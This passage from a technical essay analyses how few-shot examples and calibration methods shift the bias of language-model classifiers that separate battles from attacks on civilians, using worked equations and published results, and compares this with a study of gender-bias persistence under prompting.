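With two labels, each of these corrections amounts to moving a threshold. The model answers V only if its probability for V is higher than the estimated prior for V, which is 0.55, 0.70 or 0.65 depending on the method. The correction doesn't make the model any better at distinguishing a battle from an attack on civilians. If the model assigns V a probability of 0.62 for a real attack, the second and third methods turn a correct answer into a false excuse.

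The result depends on how well the prior is estimated. Fei and colleagues found that correcting GPT-J with "N/A", which is meant to be neutral, made it lean towards "positive" on sentiment tasks. On the three tweet tasks, with no examples in the prompt, correcting with empty inputs cut GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9, while random in-domain words raised it to 65.9. Zhou and colleagues describe another failure, on a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model leans towards saying yes. Random words also failed on this task, possibly because the model finds accidental connections between them.

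Batch estimates avoid artificial inputs and need no extra runs of the model. In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models and one example in the prompt, they gave the best average results over 13 tasks. But a batch average mixes the model's bias with the real frequency of the labels. Among the Nigerian battles and attacks on civilians, 40% are attacks. A perfect classifier that was always certain would have an average of 0.40 for V, and the correction would lower its threshold for V to 0.40. This would not change its answers, but the same correction would make a less certain model with no bias label more borderline battles as V. With all six categories, the correction would lower the scores of both V and B because they are the most common. Zhou and colleagues offer a variant with one adjustable parameter, which a user can set with labelled data.

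**A supervised correction.** Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, go beyond moving the threshold. They convert the probabilities to log-odds and fit a slope w and an intercept b:

m = ln[P(V | x, C) ÷ P(B | x, C)]

L = w × m + b

The corrected answer is V if L is positive and B if L is negative. Dividing by a label prior is the special case where w = 1 and b = −ln[P̄(V | C) ÷ P̄(B | C)]. In the example, m = ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.41. With the prior from random in-domain words, b = −0.85, so L = −0.44 and the answer is B, as before.

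A negative slope reverses the model's ranking of the texts, which no change of threshold can do. With w = −1 and b = 0, L is −0.41 and the answer is B, but every other decision is reversed too. For example, a note with a probability of 0.90 for V would also be classified as a battle. This helps only if the model gives battles a higher probability of V than it gives attacks.

Gundem and colleagues fit w and b without additional data by reusing the examples in the prompt. With four examples, they put two in a shorter prompt, have the model classify the other two, and compare the results with the known labels. They repeat this with other selections and orders, then fit an ordinary logistic regression. A penalty discourages corrections that give the same text different results when the short prompt changes. A constraint limits how far the correction can depart from the model's original answers.

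The method beat the earlier corrections on nine datasets with 4, 8 and 16 examples. In the most dramatic case, on film reviews with five grades, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2 7B from about 25% to 44% by learning a negative slope. The method's constraint only prevents the average of w ÷ √(w² + b²) over the fitted slopes from being negative, so an individual slope can be negative when a task has more than two labels. With two labels there is only one slope, and it can't be negative unless the user switches the constraint off.

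A reversal would almost certainly be a mistake for the conflict models, because they put most battles and attacks in the right category. The fit would also have to rely on the study's deliberately easy examples.

| Source of the correction | What it can repair | What it needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty input | Pull of label names and of the prompt | Label probabilities; a few additional runs per prompt | "Empty" inputs can carry a bias of their own |
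| Random in-domain words | The same, plus the pull of the vocabulary | Unlabelled texts; about 20 additional runs per prompt | Random words can form misleading connections |
| Batch of test texts | The overall pull on real texts | A batch of unlabelled texts; no additional runs | Confuses bias with real label frequencies |
| Supervised slope and intercept | Any misplaced threshold, and sometimes a reversed ranking | The labelled examples in the prompt; many additional runs | Few and possibly unrepresentative labels |

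No published test of the four methods measures false accusations and false excuses separately. Fei and colleagues come closest, showing that their correction greatly reduces GPT-J's excess of "hate" answers, but they measure success by F1. The first three methods are designed to make the model neutral on an empty, random or average text, which doesn't guarantee equal error rates. A model that is neutral in this sense will still make more errors of one kind if, for example, more battles than attacks are hard to recognise.

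With a set of labelled events that includes difficult ones, a user could move the threshold until the two error rates were equal, which would bring the legitimization bias difference to zero, or until the remaining errors did the least harm. With five examples per category, OLMo's confusions between V and B were nearly all false accusations, so a higher threshold for V would probably correct many of them. It could also create new false excuses, depending on how many real attacks are close to the threshold, which can't be determined from the published counts.

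## Why adding examples can push a classifier past neutral, or back again

After the first few examples shrink a model's lean, further examples can cause either a sign change or a rebound. In a sign change, the lean passes zero and grows in the opposite direction, so a model that condemned too readily starts to excuse too readily. In a rebound, the lean grows again in its original direction, as Gemma's appeared to do in the conflict study. One well-developed theory of in-context learning easily explains sign changes, but its simplest form rules out rebounds.

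### Examples as evidence about the task

The theory treats a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) states it in a form simple enough to fit to data. In one of the paper's tests, Llama 3.1 8B labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples rotate the labels so that each takes another's meaning. Every example is then evidence for the rotated meanings, against the usual ones that training favours.

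By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the rotated reading are its prior log odds plus the evidence from the examples:

L(N) = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

P(N) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L(N)))

N is the number of examples, and P is the probability of the rotated reading, measured as the probability that the model gives the rotated label. The prior b is negative here because training favours the usual reading. γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast additional examples lose weight. The full equation also has a term for steering (adding a vector to the model's internal activations). That term is zero when the prompt is the only influence.

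The exponent comes from assuming that the nth example adds evidence proportional to n^(−α). The total evidence from N examples is then roughly proportional to N^(1 − α), so it keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Bigelow and colleagues chose this form because earlier studies had found that language models' predictions improve with context in about this way.

In an invented case with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the rotated reading is 2% with no examples, 12% with 4, 50% with 16, 88% with 36 and 98% with 64. Each step adds the same amount of evidence, but the two middle steps raise the probability by 38 points each, and the first and last by only 10. The probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the evidence. It reaches 50% when the evidence cancels the prior, at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1 − α)), which is 16 examples here.

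On the rotated labels, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.96 with the model's actual probabilities. On the study's main tasks, the correlation was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers calculated these figures on held-out steering strengths, but each fit had already used every number of examples at other strengths. The equation therefore describes the curves very well, but nobody has shown that it can predict the effect of the thirtieth example from the first eighteen.

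The fits also use averages over 100 random sequences of examples, all of which support the same reading, and a law that holds for averages can be badly wrong for a single prompt. The conflict study has one sequence for each count, with examples from six categories.

The way models divide attention among examples may explain why evidence grows slowly. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, including Llama 3.2 3B, classify sentences using invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". About 90 attention heads, the units that draw information from earlier in the text, attend to the examples whose class matches the new sentence and copy their labels. Each head divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching examples, so each additional one gets a smaller share. This would make later examples count for less, although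 the link to Bigelow and colleagues' curve is a conjecture.

Liu (2026) disputes the Bayesian account in *In-Context Fixation*. Liu gave models descriptions of dogs and cats labelled with five nonsense words. The models then put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog" when it was the right answer. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would treat varied nonsense as uninformative, and concludes that models simply retrieve answers from the labels in the prompt. The argument isn't decisive, because eight examples with no ordinary words as answers are good evidence that the next answer won't be one either.

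### How a small shift produces a large lean

A pull towards one reading matters for normative bias if the readings draw the line between the categories in different places. In the conflict task, the competing readings might be a narrow and a broad meaning of "violence against civilians" (V). Every category has the same number of examples, so their numbers don't favour V, but together the examples may favour one meaning over the other. The broad meaning would raise the log odds of V over "battle" (B), most noticeably in borderline events. The simplest way to model this, which goes beyond Bigelow and colleagues' model, is to add the same offset to the log odds of every event.

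Suppose that the log odds of V over B follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2 for true battles and +2 for true violence against civilians. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the model answers V when the log odds are above zero. Then:

False illegitimation rate = Φ((−2 + offset) ÷ 1.2)

False legitimation rate = Φ((−2 − offset) ÷ 1.2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

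| Offset | False illegitimation | False legitimation | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 1.9% | 10.6% | −8.7 |
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0 |
| +0.25 | 7.2% | 3.0% | +4.2 |
| +0.5 | 10.6% | 1.9% | +8.7 |
| +1 | 20.2% | 0.6% | +19.6 |

A small offset of +0.5 multiplies the odds of V by about 1.65, which would raise a probability of 50% to 62%. Most events are too far from the line for this to change their label, so on 100 battles and 100 attacks on civilians, total errors rise only from about 10 to 12. But false accusations, which were exactly as common as false excuses, become more than five times as common, because more battles now fall on the V side of the line and fewer attacks on civilians fall on the other side.

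The lean also depends on how well the model separates the two categories. With an offset of zero, poorer separation makes both errors more common but creates no lean. With a fixed offset of +0.5, reducing the standard deviation from 1.2 to 0.8 cuts the difference between the two error rates from 8.7 to about 3 points, and increasing it to 1.6 raises the difference to 11.5. If the first examples improved the separation and later ones worsened it, the lean would shrink and then grow again with the offset unchanged.

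### Shift and separation in the conflict results

The same model turned around gives rough estimates of both quantities from the error rates that Muki and Owolabi published. If z(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal curve lies, then:

Separation = −z(false illegitimation rate) − z(false legitimation rate)

Offset = [z(false illegitimation rate) − z(false legitimation rate)] ÷ 2

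Both are in standard deviations. In the worked example, the separation is 3.3, and the offset of +0.5 becomes 0.42.

| Model | Separation with none, three and five per category | Offset with none, three and five per category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9, 3.5, 3.3 | +1.04, +0.22, +0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3, 3.3, 3.6 | +0.86, +0.07, 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.8, 4.1, 4.0 | +0.23, +0.73, +0.76 |
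| OLMo 2 7B | 3.9, 4.0, 3.6 | +0.20, +0.14, +0.59 |

Without examples, Gemma and Llama excused no attacks. These zeros would make both quantities infinite, so the table replaces each zero with half an error. The first values for Gemma and Llama are therefore very approximate. The calculation also ignores events the models put in one of the other four categories.

OLMo's bias difference jumped from +1.6 points with three examples per category to +10.4 with five, and the jump seems to come mainly from a moved line. The offset rose by 0.45 standard deviations, about as much as in the worked example. That rise is 2.9 times its standard error if the runs are independent, while the fall in separation is only 1.2 times its standard error. The new offset alone would have raised the bias difference to +7.6 points, and the lower separation alone would have raised it to +2.2.

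Mistral's first 18 examples also moved the line, by half a standard deviation, with no sign of worse separation.

### What steady evidence can't do

Now suppose that every example pushes in the same direction, with the diminishing strength that Bigelow and colleagues assume:

Offset after N examples = b + g × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the offset without examples, and g is positive if the examples push towards V and negative if they push towards B. N^(1 − α) always increases with N, so the offset moves only in the direction of g. If b is positive and g is negative, the offset shrinks to zero at N = (−b/g)^(1/(1 − α)) and then becomes negative. If both are positive, the offset grows from the start. Steady evidence can therefore push a model past neutral, but it can't make the offset reverse direction. The legitimization bias difference can't reverse either, as long as the separation stays the same.

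In Liu's experiments, increasing the share of one label pushed models in only one direction. Liu used prompts with eight examples, raised the number labelled "cat" from four to eight, and tested the models on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy fell as the "cat" labels increased in all six models, which had between 0.8 and 8 billion weights, though the size of the drops varied. Qwen3 8B got 42% right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog", but 0% with eight "cat" labels.

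Diminishing evidence also limits how far later examples can move the offset. The conflict prompts have 18 and 30 examples, and 30^(1 − α) is at most 1.67 times 18^(1 − α), so the last 12 examples should move the offset in the same direction as the first 18 did, and by no more than two thirds as much.

Llama and Mistral fit this pattern. Llama's offset fell by about 0.8 and then by less than 0.1, and Mistral's rose by 0.5 and then by 0.03. Gemma's reversed direction, though the reversal could be due to chance. OLMo's hardly moved with the first 18 examples and then jumped with the next 12. This jump is the clearest change between three and five examples per category, and steady evidence can't explain it. The different layout of the few-shot prompt may have contributed. If the layout pushed OLMo towards B while the examples pushed it towards V, the two effects could have cancelled out at three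 examples per category.

### More than two readings

The proof that steady examples can't cause a rebound assumes only two competing readings. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) shows that with more than two readings, examples of a single kind can first improve a model's answers and then make them worse.

GPT-4 was given examples of an altered form of addition. Measured against ordinary addition, its error rate was 75% with no examples, 34% with two and 85% with sixteen. Measured against the altered rule, its error rate was 100%, 96% and 17%. A few examples led GPT-4 to use ordinary addition, a familiar task that they resembled. It took many more for GPT-4 to follow the unfamiliar rule instead.

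The same could happen to a classifier's bias. Suppose there are three readings of the conflict categories: a broad one that the model starts with, an ordinary one, and an unusual one that fits the examples best. The ordinary reading gives balanced errors, and the other two give a bias difference of +10. If n is the amount of evidence, suppose the log weights are 0 for the broad reading, −1 + n for the ordinary one and −8 + 2n for the unusual one. The weighted average bias difference then falls from +7.3 at n = 0 to +0.9 at n = 4 and rises to +9.5 at n = 10, even though the examples favor the same reading throughout.

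Lin and Lee also explain the opposite pattern, in which errors rise and then fall as examples are added. A single example can lead the model to the wrong task. When they gave GPT-3.5 an English question with its Korean translation, then a second English question, it answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it. Their proofs cover idealised models that predict numbers from linear functions, so the mechanism is a well-motivated conjecture for text classifiers. It is also hard to rule out, because anyone can propose a third reading of the task after seeing the results.

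### Later examples that push the other way

A simpler explanation for a rebound is that the later examples differ from the earlier ones. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested prompts with a single example on tasks where a model judges whether one text follows from another. Most models, with the exception of Mistral, did best when that example was labeled "entailment" (the text does follow). If the label of one example can affect performance, there is no reason to expect every example to shift a classifier by the same amount.

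Gao and Gao measured the effect of a single example by replacing one sentence in six-example prompts with a sentence from the other class, while keeping the original label. This moved the log odds of the correct answer by 2.87 on average, a factor of about 18 in the odds. An offset of 0.5 is small in comparison. But replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length moved the log odds by only 0.08, so the models responded to the sentence's class and hardly at all to its other content.

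That is evidence that two new, correctly labelled examples of violence against civilians would not shift a model much. But the analogy is limited, because Gao and Gao used invented labels and obvious classes, such as animals and food, where each sentence clearly belongs to one class. It is less clear what counts as "violence against civilians", so an example can change what the class includes.

If the torture and looting examples in the larger conflict prompt widened the category in this way, the first three V examples would favour a narrow reading, the last two would favour a broader one, and the offset would reverse direction between 18 and 30 examples.

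### Interference between examples

Examples may also interfere with each other. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small models to predict the values of mathematical functions from examples. They then built prompts that started with examples of a linear function and switched to a quadratic one. The models predicted the quadratic function less accurately as the number of linear examples increased. Adding quadratic examples recovered some of the lost accuracy, but each one helped less than the one before.

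Theory does not predict a single direction for this effect. According to *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), longer prompts reduce random error but can also increase interference between dissimilar tasks. Which effect is stronger depends on prompt length and task similarity.

In the conflict prompts, interference could weaken the battle examples more than the V examples, or the reverse. Both studies measure the size of errors in predicted numbers, so neither shows in which direction interference would bias a classifier. Their prompts also switch from one task to another, while the conflict examples all belong to the same task.

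### Longer prompts and poorer separation

Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can reduce performance. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), the performance of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew. It fell even when the models could retrieve the relevant information perfectly, and even when that information came right before the question.

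*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) found that adding worked examples helped with reasoning problems at first, but adding more eventually made results worse than with no examples. Among classification studies, *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) reports that too many examples made some models worse at sorting software requirements. The models it tested include Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral.

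None of this work measures a lean, but the dividing-line model shows how one could arise. If the first examples improve separation and a longer prompt then makes it worse, any remaining offset will produce a growing lean.

The conflict results give this explanation little support. Mistral's separation was about the same with five examples per category as with three, and Llama's estimate went up. OLMo's went down, but the drop accounts for only a small part of its jump. Even the longer conflict prompt is short by the standards of this research.

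Performance can also drop sharply while the prompt is still short. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Llama 3.1 8B sorted news articles under four neutral topic labels with an F1 score of 0.53 without examples, 0.87 with two and 0.55 with eight.

Faulty scoring might explain some of that collapse. The study's original scoring program missed labels inside longer answers and counted those answers as wrong. Correcting this raised some of Llama 3.3 70B's scores by as much as 206%, but the U-shaped curve remained. The published table marks only the 70B model's scores as corrected. A similar fault probably didn't cause the jump in the conflict study, because Muki and Owolabi forced their models to answer in a fixed format, and an unreadable answer wouldn't count as a condemned battle anyway.

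### Label meanings fixed in training

Examples compete with what a model already associates with a label, and in small models those associations are hard to override. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights, including Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B. Some prompts had examples with correct labels, and others had examples with systematically wrong ones, such as "negative" for every positive film review.

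The detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B. On one set of film reviews, its accuracy was 90.4% without examples, 92.5% with eight correct ones and 47.4% with eight reversed ones. The model therefore followed the reversed labels about half the time. If it had fully learned the reversed meanings, its accuracy would have dropped to around 10%. On hate speech, the one normative task in the set, accuracy was 66.4% without examples, 66.8% with correct examples and 53.7% with reversed ones.

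Krishna Kumar concludes that prompts of this size can't redefine labels in models of this size. His main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but the rate is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reverse, and no answer can match both.

The accuracy figures are better evidence, and they are compatible with the Bayesian account. One reversed example lowered the model's accuracy on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The S-shaped curve gives an even split between the usual and the reversed labels at its midpoint, so eight reversed examples may have brought Llama only halfway. Bigelow and colleagues found that the same model adopted rotated sentiment labels when it had enough examples, though it needed many more than for their other tasks. Contradictory signals may instead have reduced the model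 to guessing, and only a test with more examples could distinguish these explanations.

Under other conditions, small models ignore the meaning of labels completely. When all eight examples had the same label, Liu's models repeated it even when it was clearly wrong for the new text. They could do this without learning a new rule, since copying one label is much easier than reversing the meanings of two.

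Gao and Gao's results suggest that the trained meanings of labels and the examples contribute separately to a model's answer. When the labels were real words, the attention heads that read the examples carried only the examples' influence on the answer, while the influence of the words' meanings came from elsewhere in the model. This agrees with an equation that adds a growing amount of evidence to a fixed prior.

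Examples can sometimes override training without making models worse on ordinary cases. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on altered images that contradict what they learned in training. With up to 16 examples, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply on the altered images and hardly changed on normal ones. A shifted threshold would have helped with one kind of image and hurt with the other, so the examples must have improved the models' ability to tell the images apart. Letting the models reason before they answered didn't consistently help.

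The meanings models learn in training are a plausible explanation for their initial lean, since "violence" in everyday language covers any gun battle. But a fixed prior is the constant b in the equation, so it can't make the lean return. For the lean to return, the examples would have to lose some of their influence as the prompt grows, so that the trained meaning has more effect again.

Gemma's path would fit this idea, since its offset fell from +1.04 to +0.22 and then rose part of the way back, to +0.39. OLMo's path doesn't fit, because its offset went well past its starting point and was about three times as large with five examples per category as with none.

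### Telling the explanations apart

All these explanations are conjecture for the conflict models, because Muki and Owolabi tested none of them. Tests on other tasks support some of the mechanisms, but researchers have fitted only steady evidence to many example counts, and it can't account for OLMo.

The explanations predict different results, so anyone with the conflict prompts could test them with a few more runs. They would need to record the probability each model gives V and B for every event, because moving the decision line changes the average log odds, while poorer separation changes their spread.

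| Explanation | Evidence on other tasks | Test on the conflict prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady evidence | Rotated labels (Bigelow and colleagues); one-sided labels (Liu) | Add examples of one consistent kind; the average log odds should move in one direction, by smaller and smaller steps |
| A third reading | Altered addition in GPT-4 (Lin and Lee) | Use the same consistent examples up to much higher counts; the lean should turn around without any change in their content |
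| Different later examples | Swapped sentences (Gao and Gao) | Exchange the torture and looting examples for two from the smaller prompt's range; OLMo's jump should disappear |
| Interference | Predicting mathematical functions (Rød and colleagues) | Keep all 30 examples and mix the categories; the jump should change size |
| Prompt length | Lower accuracy on long inputs (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*) | Pad the 18-example prompt with neutral text to the length of the larger one; the lean should grow |
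| Trained label meanings | Reversed labels (Krishna Kumar) | Replace the category names with invented words; the starting lean should shrink |

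## Whether prompting moves bias from the model to the prompt

Muki and Owolabi conclude from their results that few-shot prompting "appears to shift" the source of bias "from model-internal representations to prompt-induced ones". If so, an organisation that sorts conflict reports with a few-shot prompt should check its examples first, and would gain little by switching to a fairer model. In *Bias after Prompting*, a study from Apple, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion about gender stereotypes. They found that a model's own biases largely survive prompting, so the model itself needs fixing.

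### The argument and its two readings

Muki and Owolabi state only the conclusion, but the argument behind it seems to be this:

1. Examples change a model's bias, although its weights stay the same.
2. The bias that remains depends on the prompt and no longer on the model.
3. So the source of the bias has moved from the model to the prompt.

The first premise holds for all four general models when the prompt goes from no examples to five per category, though the prompt's layout changed too. But this does little to support the argument, because a model's answer always depends on both its weights and its prompt. A new prompt can change the result even if the model's own bias is unchanged.

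The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which needs two kinds of evidence. One model should show different biases with different sets of examples, and different models should show the same bias with the same set. Muki and Owolabi have some evidence of the second kind but little of the first, because they drew both few-shot prompts from a single pool of examples. The only model whose internals they analyzed was AfroConfliBERT, which can't use few-shot examples, so the phrase "model-internal representations" is an interpretation of the outputs.

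The conclusion can mean two things. On a strong reading, the prompt replaces the model's bias. On a weak reading, it adds to it. A simple equation covers both:

Bias with examples = w × (bias without examples) + prompt effect

In the strong reading, w is 0 and the prompt's effect replaces the model's original bias. In the weak reading, w is 1 and the effect is added to that bias. If two models have biases of +18 and +3 points and the prompt has an effect of +5, both end at +5 under the strong reading. Under the weak reading they end at +23 and +8, still 15 points apart. When w is between 0 and 1, the examples remove part of the original bias.

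### The conflict results fit neither reading well

Without examples, the four general models ranged from +2.5 to +18.3 points. With five examples per category, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo scored between +8.1 and +10.4, as expected from a shared prompt effect.

But Llama was given the same examples in the same order and ended at zero. It differs from the other three by 3.6 to 4.7 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, so chance is a poor explanation.

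The agreement of the other three is also weaker evidence of a shared prompt effect than it seems, because some three of any four numbers will be closest together. With three examples per category, the closest three were Gemma, Llama and OLMo, which were within 2.6 points of one another, while Mistral was far above them at +9.2. With five, the closest three were Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, which were about as close, within 2.3 points, but at a different level. A shared prompt effect would have to not apply to Mistral with three examples and to Llama with five.

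If examples gradually replaced a model's bias, adding more should bring the models closer together. The standard deviation across the four models was 7.4 points with no examples, 3.6 with three per category and 4.9 with five. The spread narrowed and then widened, but four models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The weak reading fits the results less well because it predicts that the same prompt changes every model's bias by the same amount. With five examples per category, bias was lower than without examples in Gemma and Llama but higher in Mistral and OLMo. The change in layout can't fully explain this, since the layout stayed the same between three and five examples per category and the changes in bias still ranged from −1.5 to +8.8 points. If we again treat the runs as independent, differences that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

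The value of w that best fits the four models is about −0.25, which would mean that models with a stronger lean without examples have a slightly weaker one once examples are added. The corresponding correlation is −0.37, but its 95% interval runs from −0.98 to +0.92, so the data are compatible with almost any relationship.

Across the two few-shot prompts, roughly 63% of the variation in bias (measured as sums of squares) lies between models and 15% between prompts. The remaining 22% combines noise with differences in how the models reacted to the change of prompt. If the prompt alone determined bias, as the strong reading holds, the share between models should be close to zero. The comparison is a little unfair to that reading because the two prompts share 18 examples.

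So the models still differed when they were given the same examples, but not in the way they had differed before. The simplest description is that the effect of the examples depended on the model, which statisticians call an interaction.

Research on accuracy has found the same dependence. *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning* (2024) concludes that the best choice of examples depends on the model as well as the data. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which Lu and colleagues put four examples with balanced labels into all 24 possible orders. Orders that worked well for one model didn't reliably work for others. If a good prompt doesn't carry over between models, there is little reason to expect a prompt's bias to carry over.

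### How the Apple study measured persistence

The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that social biases a model acquires in training reappear after it is adapted to a task. Earlier tests mostly adapted models by fine-tuning and found little correlation between their biases before and after. Sivakumar and colleagues tested adaptation by prompting, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B.

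The main test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. One occupation is stereotypically male and the other stereotypically female, and the model has to identify which one the pronoun refers to. Half the sentences are ambiguous, like "The lawyer rang the secretary because he was late", while the grammar of the other half allows only one answer.

To measure a model's own bias, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the two occupations as continuations of a text. They then asked the same questions in multiple-choice form, with "Unknown" as a third option, both without examples and with three. The measure was the same in each case:

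Occupation bias = (how often the model picks the occupation when the pronoun is male) − (how often it picks it when the pronoun is female)

If a model picks "carpenter" 80% of the time with a male pronoun and 30% with a female one, the bias for that occupation is +50 points. The size of the model's overall bias is the average of the absolute values across all 40 occupations. Transfer is the Pearson correlation between the 40 occupation biases before and after prompting, using five random seeds.

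| Model | Own bias | Prompt without examples | Prompt with three examples | Correlation of own bias with three-example bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | uncertain | 29.2 | 0.98 |

The paper's figures for Mistral without examples are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in every column. That looks like a copying mistake, so the table omits the value.

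Prompting hardly changed which occupations the models treated as male or female. The result was similar for versions of Mistral and Falcon without instruction training, and for Llama 3 8B when it reasoned before answering. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), varied the number of examples from 3 to 30 and found no significant effect on the correlation. The conflict study's few-shot prompts, with 18 and 30 examples, both fall within that range.

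Sivakumar and colleagues also looked for bias inside a model, which the conflict study did not do. In Mistral, they recorded how strongly each of 1,024 attention heads linked occupations to pronouns. The pattern was almost the same with and without the multiple-choice prompt. Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with their average cut the model's own bias from 34 to 27 points, so part of the bias is in the model itself. But the prompt they tested had no examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether adding examples would make other heads contribute to the bias.

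### Twenty to a hundred examples

The researchers then tested Llama 3 8B with 20 to 100 examples in three types of prompt: stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and neutral. The correct answer fits the stereotype in stereotyped examples and contradicts it in counter-stereotyped ones. The neutral prompts mixed these two kinds in roughly equal parts with ambiguous sentences whose correct answer was "Unknown". Each cell gives the average bias, then the percentage accuracy on unambiguous sentences. Without examples, the average bias was 27.8 and the accuracy was 94.9%.

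| Examples | Neutral | Counter-stereotyped | Stereotyped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 26.3, 96.7 | 24.3, 97.4 | 27.1, 97.9 |
| 40 | 20.6, 88.3 | 25.4, 94.9 | 30.8, 95.4 |
| 60 | 21.2, 88.9 | 22.2, 86.9 | 30.2, 96.2 |
| 80 | 22.1, 88.0 | 19.3, 87.7 | 28.8, 93.6 |
| 100 | 18.3, 83.1 | 20.6, 90.5 | 30.6, 96.9 |

The correlation with the model's own bias stayed between 0.90 and 0.97 throughout, but the size of the bias changed with the content of the prompt. With 100 examples, the bias was 10 points higher after stereotyped examples than after counter-stereotyped ones.

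Neutral examples reduced the bias by about a third, but accuracy fell by almost 12 points. Part of the reduction in bias may come from the model answering "Unknown" more often, since that was the correct answer in a third of the neutral examples. A model that always answered "Unknown" would have no measured bias but would get every unambiguous sentence wrong. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell with counter-stereotyped examples, which never had "Unknown" as the answer.

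The bias also changed unevenly as the researchers added examples. With neutral examples, it fell sharply between 20 and 40, rose slowly until 80 and fell again at 100. A second series of prompts, with occupations that don't appear in the test, suggests that the number of examples explains little of this unevenness. Going from 60 to 80 neutral examples raised the bias by 0.9 points in the first series and lowered it by 5.4 in the second, and at 80 the two series differed by 6.6 points. Two series aren't enough to separate the effect of changing the occupations from chance, but anyone who had seen only one of them might have attributed a rebound, or a steep decline, to the number of examples.

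Average bias fell to its lowest, 15.1 points, with 100 counter-stereotyped examples that included more of the occupations on which the model was most biased. On unambiguous sentences, the bias often changed sign, even for strongly stereotyped occupations such as carpenter and construction worker, but the overall correlation was still 0.91.

### Statements that reversed the stereotype

Sivakumar and colleagues began the prompt with a sentence that reversed the stereotype, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. This one sentence had an effect that 100 examples did not. A milder version said "most" instead of "all". Each table cell gives the average bias and its correlation with the model's own bias.

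| Model | No statement | "All" | "Most" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8, +0.98 | 18.1, −0.62 | 9.3, −0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9, +0.94 | 29.0, −0.80 | 18.1, −0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | uncertain | 15.9, −0.56 | 19.9, −0.62 |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2, +0.97 | 15.5, +0.87 | 12.3, +0.58 |

In three of the four models the correlation became negative, so the models now tended to treat occupations as female that they had previously treated as male. Adding irrelevant statements, such as that all people are alive, left Llama 3 8B's bias and correlation almost unchanged, which rules out the addition of a sentence alone as the cause.

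The most striking case is Llama 3 70B, which had the smallest bias of the four models. The "all" statement reversed that bias and made it nearly three times as large. On unambiguous sentences that fit the usual stereotype, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 83%, so it sometimes followed the statement even when the grammar of the sentence contradicted it. This is better evidence for the strong reading than anything in the conflict study, although the paper that reports it mainly concludes that biases persist.

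Falcon kept its original pattern, though its bias fell by about half. Sivakumar's team suggest that a model needs good reasoning ability for such prompts to work. Falcon had the lowest score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and the models with higher scores reversed more strongly under the "all" statement, but with only four models this could easily be a coincidence.

A statement about all drummers also differs from an example because it gives the model a general rule for the kind of choice it has to make. None of the conflict prompts contains a rule like "all clashes with separatists are attacks on civilians", so the reversal shows that text in a prompt can have this effect, but it isn't evidence of how 18 or 30 solved cases usually affect a model.

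### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation compares the pattern of biases, ignoring their overall size and any amount added equally to all of them. Six invented occupations illustrate how much it can miss. The last two columns show each bias after a shift against its stereotype, first by 10 points and then by 70.

| Occupation | Own bias | Halved | 30 added to all | Pushed by 10 | Pushed by 70 |
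| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +60 | +30 | +90 | +50 | −10 |
| B | +40 | +20 | +70 | +30 | −30 |
| C | +20 | +10 | +50 | +10 | −50 |
| D | −20 | −10 | +10 | −10 | +50 |
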